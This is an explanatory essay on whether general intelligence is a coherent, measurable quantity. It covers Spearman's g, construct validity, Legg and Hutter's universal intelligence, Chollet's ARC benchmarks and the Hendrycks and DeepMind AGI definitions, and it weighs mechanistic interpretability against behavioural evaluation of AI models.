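# Is general intelligence a coherent, measurable thing, and should AI researchers study mechanisms or behaviour first?

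## Two questions about AI intelligence, and the ideas they rest on

General intelligence is a supposed single ability that helps with mental tasks of every kind, from algebra to reading a map. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether people have such an ability. AI researchers took up the term and the argument when language models (programs that learn to predict text) began to do well on tests in many subjects. They also disagree about whether to study a model's mechanisms (what happens inside it) or its behaviour (what it does) first.

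In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. It solved them well enough that they called their paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Four years earlier, the AI researcher François Chollet had argued that a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures skill and not intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) contrasts these views and adds that AI researchers have mostly debated them without reading the psychologists, who had already defined the disputed term.

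*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives a reason to look inside GPT-4. Two models can return identical answers while one uses a robust method and the other a brittle shortcut, and a reader of the answers alone cannot tell which is which. But the survey also warns that an analysis of internals often finds one pathway behind a behaviour and misses others, and that outsiders often cannot access the internals. Even with a perfect account of the computation, Bubeck and Chollet could still disagree about which computations deserve to be called intelligent.

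So there are two questions here:

- Does "general intelligence" name one real quantity that tests can measure, or is it a label for many abilities that people could weight in many ways?
- Should researchers first work out the mechanisms inside AI models, or first study what the models do?

Answering one question does not commit anyone to an answer to the other. The psychologists Kovacs and Conway (2019) deny that people have a single general ability, and they want their field to concentrate on cognitive processes and neural mechanisms. Charles Spearman, who started the argument, believed in something close to a single ability and worked only from scores.

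### Constructs

Nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. Psychologists postulate such properties, which they call constructs, and infer them from measurements. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to investigate it.

Their example starts with a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) This correlation is enough to describe how well the test predicts sweating. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat when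 they fail. The psychologist then needs evidence to help decide between these explanations. Suppose that scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, that patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than other groups, and that scores have almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety would then seem a fairly good explanation of the scores, and ambition a poor one.

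Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from its network, so people who use the same word differently can disagree about what the same evidence shows. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Much of the disagreement over GPT-4's intelligence seems to be of this kind.

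The history of temperature measurement is a hopeful precedent for measuring intelligence. People first judged heat by touch, which is unreliable, and then noticed that a column of mercury expanded when things felt hotter. Observers agreed more about the mercury than about the feeling, and melting points measured with it were nearly constant. Physicists later explained the expansion with the kinetic theory of heat. By then, nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch. Cronbach and Meehl thought that intelligence testing had made some of the same progress. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test because it agreed with schoolteachers, but by 1955 they would trust the test over three teachers who called a high-scoring child stupid. Intelligence testing still lacked an equivalent of the kinetic theory more than sixty years later, when Kovacs and Conway could find no adequate psychological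 explanation of why scores on different tests correlate.

### Spearman's correlations and the general factor

That scores do go together was Spearman's discovery. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared pupils' rankings in school subjects with their musical ability and with how finely they could tell two tones apart. At one preparatory school he observed these correlations:

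| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and they have found it repeatedly with other tests and populations. Researchers have since found it among AI benchmarks too.

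Spearman went further and argued that the correlations had one source. He took two groups of measures, p and q, and computed

$$\frac{r_{pq}}{\sqrt{r_{pp}\, r_{qq}}}$$

where $r_{pq}$ is the average correlation between members of different groups, and $r_{pp}$ and $r_{qq}$ are the average correlations within each group. The division corrects for how noisily each measure picks up whatever its group has in common. A result of 1 means that what the first group shares is the same thing as what the second group shares. Over twelve pairs of groups, the average came to 1.00. Only when he compared very similar activities did something specific remain: for two Latin exercises against two French ones the figure was 0.86. He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because all of them draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The parenthesis concedes a lot, and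 so does the size of the sample: the main correlation with pitch at this school rested on 22 pupils.

Later psychologists extract the general factor, or g, with factor analysis, which looks for the single dimension that accounts for the most shared variation in a set of scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) states that g usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical summary, from psychological g, a supposed single cause that produces it. Psychologists have proposed several candidates for this cause, including mental energy, processing speed and a particular brain network.

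Hardly anyone disputes psychometric g. Kovacs and Conway point out that a general factor follows mathematically whenever all the correlations between tests are positive (the positive manifold), so reporting one mostly restates that pattern in a more sophisticated form. A general factor doesn't imply a single cause. Suppose the first of three tests needs memory and attention, the second attention and vocabulary, and the third vocabulary and memory, and that these three processes are unrelated. Any two tests share one process, so if all the processes count equally, every pair correlates at 0.5. In a standard principal components analysis, one dimension then accounts for two-thirds of the total variance, although no process is used in all three tests.

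Godfrey Thomson made an argument of this kind against Spearman in 1916. Conway and colleagues report that, in recent simulations, either a single general ability or a set of overlapping processes can account for the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway compare g, on the overlap view, to socioeconomic status. Status is a summary of income, education and so on, so it doesn't cause anyone to earn a high income.

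Even so, g is useful. Burgoyne (2022) insists that g on its own describes the positive manifold and does not explain it, but also calls g obviously important because it predicts so many life outcomes. General factors from different test batteries also correlate above 0.95, provided that each battery is broad enough. Defenders of a single ability cite that agreement. Kovacs and Conway accept it too, but take it to show only that an index of many abilities need not be arbitrary. The agreement seems to be evidence that g is stable but not, by itself, evidence about what g is. To find that out, psychologists need more than correlations between test scores.

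### What a system can do and what it did

Capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and performance is what it did on a given test. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that AI researchers often report performance as if it were capability.

A system can have a capability and still fail a test of it. Cronbach and Meehl mention pupils who do badly on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, so their low scores partly reflect poor reading. A language model can lose marks because the answer key contains a mistake. Conversely, if a benchmark's questions end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may recite answers to problems of a kind it cannot solve.

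Some results are hard to place on either side. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a problem, or renaming the people in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. Perhaps the models can do the arithmetic and the new wording interfered, or perhaps they never could and succeeded before only because the wording was familiar. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a useful distinction from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen: if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test is still measuring what it should, but if only the score rises, the test was a poor measure. By this standard, training a model on tasks like those in a benchmark is fine as long as the model also improves at work outside the benchmark.

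Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt.

### Behaviour, mechanism and Marr's three levels

Behavioural evaluation means studying a model only through its inputs and outputs. In Barez and colleagues' notation, a model is a function $f_\theta$ with internal parameters $\theta$, and the researcher looks at pairs $(x, f_\theta(x))$ for inputs $x$ in a finite test set. Behavioural evaluation includes benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The method is quick and cheap, and it works on models whose owners keep the internals private.

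Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by finding the internal computations that produce it and testing them through intervention. For Barez and colleagues, the research must examine the model's internal activity or parameters and make a causal claim. Others use the term more loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four senses, ranging from the strict causal one, through any work that looks inside a model, to anything the interpretability community publishes. Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish his work from methods that only highlight which parts of an input matter.

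To see how behaviour and mechanism relate, it helps to have a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in the book *Vision* (1982). Marr separated three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes, illustrates them with a cash register:

- The computational level is about what the register computes. It adds, and addition obeys certain rules: adding zero changes nothing, for instance, and the order of the numbers makes no difference.
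- The algorithmic level is about the procedure. The register adds the rightmost digits first and carries when the sum exceeds 9. For 47 + 38 it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and gets 85.
- The implementation level is about the hardware, here wires and transistors.

Each level doesn't fully determine the one below it. A machine could also reach 85 by starting at 47 and counting up 38 times. Carrying digits doesn't require a machine, since a clerk could do it with a pencil.

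Behavioural evaluation corresponds only roughly to Marr's top level, and mechanistic interpretability only roughly to the lower two. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, renames Marr's computational level the behavioural level, which does no harm for many purposes. But the two can differ, because the behaviour of a cash register that fails to carry isn't addition. Behavioural work can also provide evidence about the lower levels. The faulty register will answer 75 to 47 + 38, and anyone who sees a few such mistakes can guess that it works column by column. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the analysis of systematic errors among the ways to infer a system's internal procedure, though outputs can't show directly that the guess is right.

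### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

When a language model processes a word, each part of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers first hoped to interpret these one neuron at a time, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They now mostly look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent something. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction $\phi$ in the space of activations, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ gives its strength when the activations are $h$. For example, researchers have found such a direction for refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may be only one of several ways a model represents refusal, and that some features do not seem to be directions.

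A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a computation. In the standard example, a model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of its attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) find an earlier "A", and others attend to what came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this explanation is incomplete because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

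A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read information, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A worse problem in early probing work was that, without careful controls, many probes appeared to extract more from random representations than from trained ones.

Researchers can remedy both problems by intervening on the model. They delete a component, copy in activity from another run, or strengthen a feature, then check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Neuroscientists can rarely do this to a brain with any precision, whereas anyone with a model's weights can do it repeatedly. But, as Barez and colleagues stress, changing a behaviour is a much weaker achievement than identifying the mechanism behind it.

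### Who holds what

On whether general intelligence is one real quantity:

- It is a single ability that causes performance on all kinds of tests. Spearman held roughly this view, and Arthur Jensen defended it for human beings in the late twentieth century.
- It is something that tests can score in a machine, whatever its cause. Bubeck and colleagues claimed to see signs of it in GPT-4, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 to define artificial general intelligence by comparison with a well-educated adult.
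- Benchmarks measure something else. Chollet says skill; David Ilić and Gilles Gignac prefer the word "achievement".
- It is an index of many abilities. Thomson, and Kovacs and Conway, argue this about people. Krakauer would have AI researchers talk about the dimensions of intelligence instead.

On whether to begin with mechanisms or behaviour:

- Aim for a complete causal understanding of the model, even at great cost. Leo Gao argues for this.
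- Use internals where they help with a practical safety problem, and don't wait for complete understanding. This is Neel Nanda's position.
- Begin with what the system is for. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* recommends reasoning from the training objective, which researchers understand well, to the behaviour, which they understand less well.
- Measure capabilities from many test scores, with better statistics. Kearns works this way, though without claiming that it has to come first.
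- Use behavioural tests for breadth and speed, and mechanistic analysis where a causal explanation is necessary. Barez and colleagues take this line.

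## The case that general intelligence can be defined and scored

If general intelligence is measurable, we should be able to specify exactly what to measure. Four proposals, dating from 2007 to March 2026, try to do this. They define intelligence by what a system achieves or how efficiently it learns, and none depends on psychological g, the supposed single cause behind people's test scores. A critic therefore can't refute them just by showing that intelligence comes from many separate processes.

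### Reward in every computable environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went through dozens of definitions of intelligence and settled on a common core: how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into an equation. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number the agent tries to accumulate. Chess fits this scheme, and so does guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The universal intelligence of an agent is

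$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score.
- $\mu$ is an environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some idealised computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
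- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simple environments more weight so that agents that use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, would do well on average. For example, if an intelligence test asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, perhaps without noticing. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

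In a toy case, only two environments exist, both simplified from examples in the paper. In each, the agent presses one of two buttons every round.

- Alternation: in round $k$ the agent earns $2^{-k}$ if it presses a different button from last time.
- Slide: the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. The first button means "rest" and earns $2^{-k-4}$. The second means "climb" and earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and earns $2^{-k}$ whatever it presses.

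A greedy agent chooses the action with the highest reward in the current round. It alternates in the first game, for a total of 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2, but it never climbs the slide, so it gets only 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16 there. A stubborn agent always presses the second button. It gets nothing in the first game and 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3 on the slide.

Now suppose that alternation has a complexity of 2 bits and the slide 4 bits. (These values are invented.) The weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and the greedy agent wins easily. But suppose someone picks a different reference machine, one with a built-in command for slides, so that the slide takes 1 bit and alternation takes 5. The ranking reverses:

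| Agent | Alternation reward | Slide reward | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.129 | 0.047 |
| Stubborn | 0 | 1/3 | 0.021 | 0.167 |

Legg and Hutter argue that, over the full set of environments, the measure ranks simple agents sensibly on any natural choice of machine. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI scores highest. It is an imaginary agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

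Nobody can calculate the score of a real agent, though. To be certain that a program is the shortest description of an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever and no general procedure can identify which ones. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this difficulty, known as the halting problem, as the reason the measure is incomputable. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, anyone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather have a clean definition and approximate it, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) set out to do.

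The choice of reference machine seems to me the more serious problem, both in the toy case and in the literature.

Any reference machine can simulate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of that program. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of machine to matter little for highly capable agents, but admitted that it can change how agents rank and that they had no elegant solution.

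Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how bad this problem can get. For any computable rule of behaviour, however silly, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a heavy weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but after the first deviation it never gives any reward again. With such weights, the silly rule can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and the original AIXI can score close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone finds a natural reference machine. The machines in their proofs look contrived, but nobody has stated a convincing criterion that excludes them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers only a partial criterion, which is that a class of natural machines must not be able to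 give other machines arbitrary weights.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, answers both objections by using a language model as the reference machine. The test consists of sequences to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". A short English description of the pattern is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of an item has two parts:

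- the cost of the description in bits, which is higher the less probable the model finds the wording after seeing the sequence;
- the logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model needs to carry the description out.

The quantity is computable in principle if it counts running time as well as length, and in practice a search for short descriptions gives an upper bound on it. Across twelve language models, success fell as the calculated difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79), and the models' resulting ability scores correlated at 0.76 with a capability index from the research group Epoch AI.

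That is good evidence that complexity can predict difficulty without reference to how many people solve an item. But Hernández-Orallo's test has human culture built in, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that favoured no species or culture. The test also covers only passive prediction, so the test-taker never has to interact with an environment. Legg and Hutter had criticised the original version for the same reason. Their own measure remains mostly a conceptual tool. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, uses it to argue that intelligence is a continuum, so an exact threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unnecessary.

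### Efficiency at learning new skills

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by its results, regardless of how it gets them. If an impossibly large table of ready-made answers earned high rewards in every environment, they would call it intelligent. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had.

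Two programs could play a new card game equally well even if programmers wrote the game's best strategies into one and gave it ten million practice games, while the other started with the rules and played fifty. They would score the same on a test of card play, but Chollet would call the second program far more intelligent because it reached the same skill with much less prior knowledge and practice. If the rules changed, the first program would need new strategies from its programmers and many more practice games.

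To measure this, a tester has to control both knowledge and experience. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how it tries to do so in its series of benchmarks. The tasks use only what the designers call core knowledge: that objects persist, that shapes have symmetries, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They exclude words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". In the original 2019 version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every task is different, so memorised answers don't help.

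Hernández-Orallo objects that these tests don't actually use Chollet's formal theory. People designed most of the tasks by hand and set the difficulty by human performance, and new versions have replaced several earlier ones as AI systems mastered them. The objection seems fair for the early versions, which scored correct answers but not efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's definition. It consists of small games without instructions, and it scores systems on how many moves they need to finish a game they have never seen, compared with people. Blind trial and error uses up moves, and the designers also check that a program pressing buttons at random can't get past the introductory level in a million steps. They use a little complexity theory to check that the games are new. If one program can solve two games and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games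 are probably too similar.

A harder objection, which the ARC Prize Foundation concedes, is that developers can train models to do well on novel puzzles too. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the correct solutions until the test puzzles are hardly new to it. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with the first two versions of its benchmark, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the benchmark's own code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. In response, the foundation makes the private games quite unlike the public ones.

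This helps, but the score still leaves out much of what Chollet wanted to divide by. It counts only moves, so a system can reason for any length of time between them, and its developers can train it on any amount of data, without penalty. Nobody has measured the system's experience, so the test relies on the novelty of the games instead.

### A checklist from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It specifies these abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of factor analyses of ability tests. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

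*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how the broad abilities became a test for machines. From a standard list of sixteen, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, and arranged the rest into ten domains worth ten points each. They divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and understanding other people's beliefs, and one each for planning and adapting to rules that change without warning. A grader decides whether a system can do each kind of task, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions.

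These are the scores they published:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
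| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are now well behind the frontier, so their totals don't describe the best current models. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two in August 2026.

Both models scored zero for memory storage, meaning that neither could learn something on Monday and still know it on Friday. Developers work around this by feeding a model long documents or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and want to test for the missing ability itself, because using a strength to cover for it makes the system look more general than it is.

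One objection is that the weights are arbitrary. The list of sixteen abilities treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability, whereas here they are two domains that together make up 20% of the total. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine domains equally raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 61% and GPT-4's from 27% to 28%. These changes are small, but other choices matter more. Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a formula that penalises uneven abilities, and it gives GPT-5 only 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede the point about weights. They add that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

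Legg and Hutter had raised a deeper objection to tests of this kind in 2007. Human intelligence tests work partly because psychologists can assume that the person taking one isn't just a collection of tricks for answering such tests, and they can't assume this about a computer. A program might complete number series and verbal analogies well enough to get a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the evidence that a test measures reasoning in people comes from its links to other things people do, and researchers have to establish those links again for machines.

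Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial reply. They specify tasks rather than a dataset, so a grader can rephrase questions or invent new ones, and a system that has only memorised a test should fail. This works better against memorised answers than against narrow tricks, and it leaves a lot to the grader. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for naming a precise comparison group, but points out that it doesn't settle whether success with prompting is enough.

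### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind's proposal also compares AI systems with people, but it doesn't give a total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten cognitive faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

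The procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, which means that developers have never had access to them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, report what percentage of the people the system outperforms, along with the uncertainty.

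The result is a profile of how a system compares with a sample of people on ten faculties. A system below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some things that most people can do, while a system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical systems and don't score any real one. When they wrote, there were hardly any good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

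The human sample is an improvement because researchers can use it to estimate how few people would score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare models with a "well-educated adult", but by their own account a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered every domain, which is far more than a degree requires.

Burnell and colleagues also say that they measure what a system accomplishes, not how, and they cite Marr for the distinction. This lets them compare a brain with any kind of software. It also commits them to testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, which leads to the main objection. If a model does better because engineers wrote a better harness (the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools), then on this approach the system has become more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And if a system looks up historical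 dates online, a test meant to measure its memory measures how well it searches instead.

They raise these problems themselves and reply that outsiders often can't separate a model from its tools, that testing the model alone would reveal little about the product people use, and that human participants should at least have the same tools. They leave the rest to be decided for each test. Hendrycks and colleagues would count the online search as a contortion that hides a missing ability. Although the two lists of ten look alike, a model with a good search tool could do well on one and badly on the other.

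Percentiles also stop being informative once a system beats everyone in the sample. Legg and Hutter rejected IQ-style scores for machines in 2007 for a related reason, because such scores only place someone relative to a group, and some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others. Legg also co-wrote the DeepMind framework. The two positions are compatible, since a measure of reaching human level needn't work far beyond it, but this limit means the profile can't replace the universal measure.

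### Strength and the football quotient

None of the four proposals rules out the sceptical view that "intelligence" is only a name for a set of separate abilities. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), accepts something like this view but denies that it matters. He treats concepts as bundles of useful correlations.

For example, "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" means that Tyson would win at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling, gripping and so on. The claim can be true without there being an essence of strength. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might box better and the other might lift more. People still use the word "strength" because these abilities go together often enough that listing them each time would be a waste of effort. If arm strength turned out to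 have nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights, people should stop using the word.

Alexander then argues that intelligence passes the same test. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, correlate at 0.72, almost as strongly as the grip strengths of a person's two hands, which correlate at 0.76. Strength has no single cause either. Age, health, hormones and exercise all affect many muscles at once, just as schooling, nutrition and brain size affect many mental abilities. In AI, the common influences are computing power and training data, and GPT-4 beat GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT. This fits well with Kovacs and Conway's view that g is a useful index and not a cause.

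One reply is that the argument holds for people but doesn't carry over to machines. A football quotient, or FQ, could add up scores for dribbling, shooting, passing and so on. It might undervalue goalkeepers, and two players with the same FQ could have quite different strengths, but it would distinguish good players from bad ones and probably predict who would be good at basketball.

The FQ could also include a written test on the rules. Among people, knowing the rules and playing well probably correlate, since those who play tend to learn them. GPT-4 would do very well on the test but could not play in the match, while a trained monkey might be able to play but fail the test. The FQ works for people because nearly all of them have legs, eyes, a working memory and a language, so they differ mostly in degree. AI systems can lack any of these entirely. Whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving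 car is therefore a bad question, much worse than the one about Tyson and Schwarzenegger.

The reply limits Alexander's argument more than it refutes it. Both sides agree that a summary is only as good as the correlations behind it, and those depend on which systems are compared. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which share a developer and a model family, seven of the ten domain scores in *A Definition of AGI* rose and none fell, so "more intelligent" is a reasonable summary. But the memory storage score stayed at zero, so anyone who inferred from the higher total that GPT-5 would remember last week's conversation would have been wrong.

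## The case that general intelligence is not one quantity

Some critics of "general intelligence" would object even to a summary score that predicts well. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that people are specialists, so "general" is the wrong word for them and for any machine that matches them. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept that intelligence can be broad, but deny that anyone can add up its parts without making arbitrary choices. Three researchers in Copenhagen want to stop talking about intelligence and instead measure how broadly AI systems perform. People often treat these as one argument, but you could accept any one and reject the other two.

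### Whether people are general

According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun argued on a podcast in December 2025 that people say "general" when they mean "human-level", although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His main example was chess. Playing it well requires exploring a large tree of possible moves, and people don't have enough memory for that, so computers beat them easily.

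Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so in theory they can learn anything computable. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but was more impressed that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

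LeCun and three colleagues answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they confused the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could compute anything in principle, its limited memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better.

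Both sides bring up the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, it says that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. For example, suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and guesses the third. A learner that always guesses that the second digit will repeat is right for four of the eight possible sequences, and so is one that always guesses that it will change. Every other learner also gets four right, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another.

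But suppose that 000 and 111 make up half of all cases, and the other six sequences share the rest equally. The learner that predicts repetition is then right two-thirds of the time, and the other learner is right one-third of the time. The theorem therefore allows a learner to do well on all the problems that are likely to come up, however varied they are.

Goldfeder and colleagues seem to overstate what the theorem shows when they use it against Legg and Hutter's universal measure, which gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. They also argue that an agent with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. This assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the others, but someone who has learned to count sheep can count apples too.

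The theorem doesn't much support Hassabis's view either. A machine that can run any program still needs a way to infer the right one from limited data, and any such method will suit some problems better than others. Being approximately a Turing machine is also a weak requirement, since an ordinary laptop meets it.

"General" is more useful as a comparative term, like "tall", than as an absolute one. Nothing can learn every possible task within realistic limits, and with unlimited time and memory even a laptop with suitable software could. People are more general than chess programs because they can also learn medicine and plumbing. Computers beat Magnus Carlsen, which shows that people are far from the best possible chess players, but people can learn chess even though evolution didn't prepare them for it, and that is evidence of their generality.

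Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace the goal of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They would measure a system by how fast it learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject the word "general" and don't want to use people as the benchmark.

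They require any such goal to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they argue that OpenAI's definition of AGI (systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) is not assessable because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. Their own definition has much the same problem, since "any task humans can do" is also a long list, someone has to choose which new skills to time, and they leave others to define "useful".

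Goldfeder and colleagues claim that, in practice, specialised AI systems will outperform general ones. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, became so good partly because its designers concentrated on proteins, whereas training one model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore doubt that the best system for predicting protein shapes will also fold laundry, unless it has specialised parts. This exception is a large concession, because a system with many specialised parts would still look general to its users.

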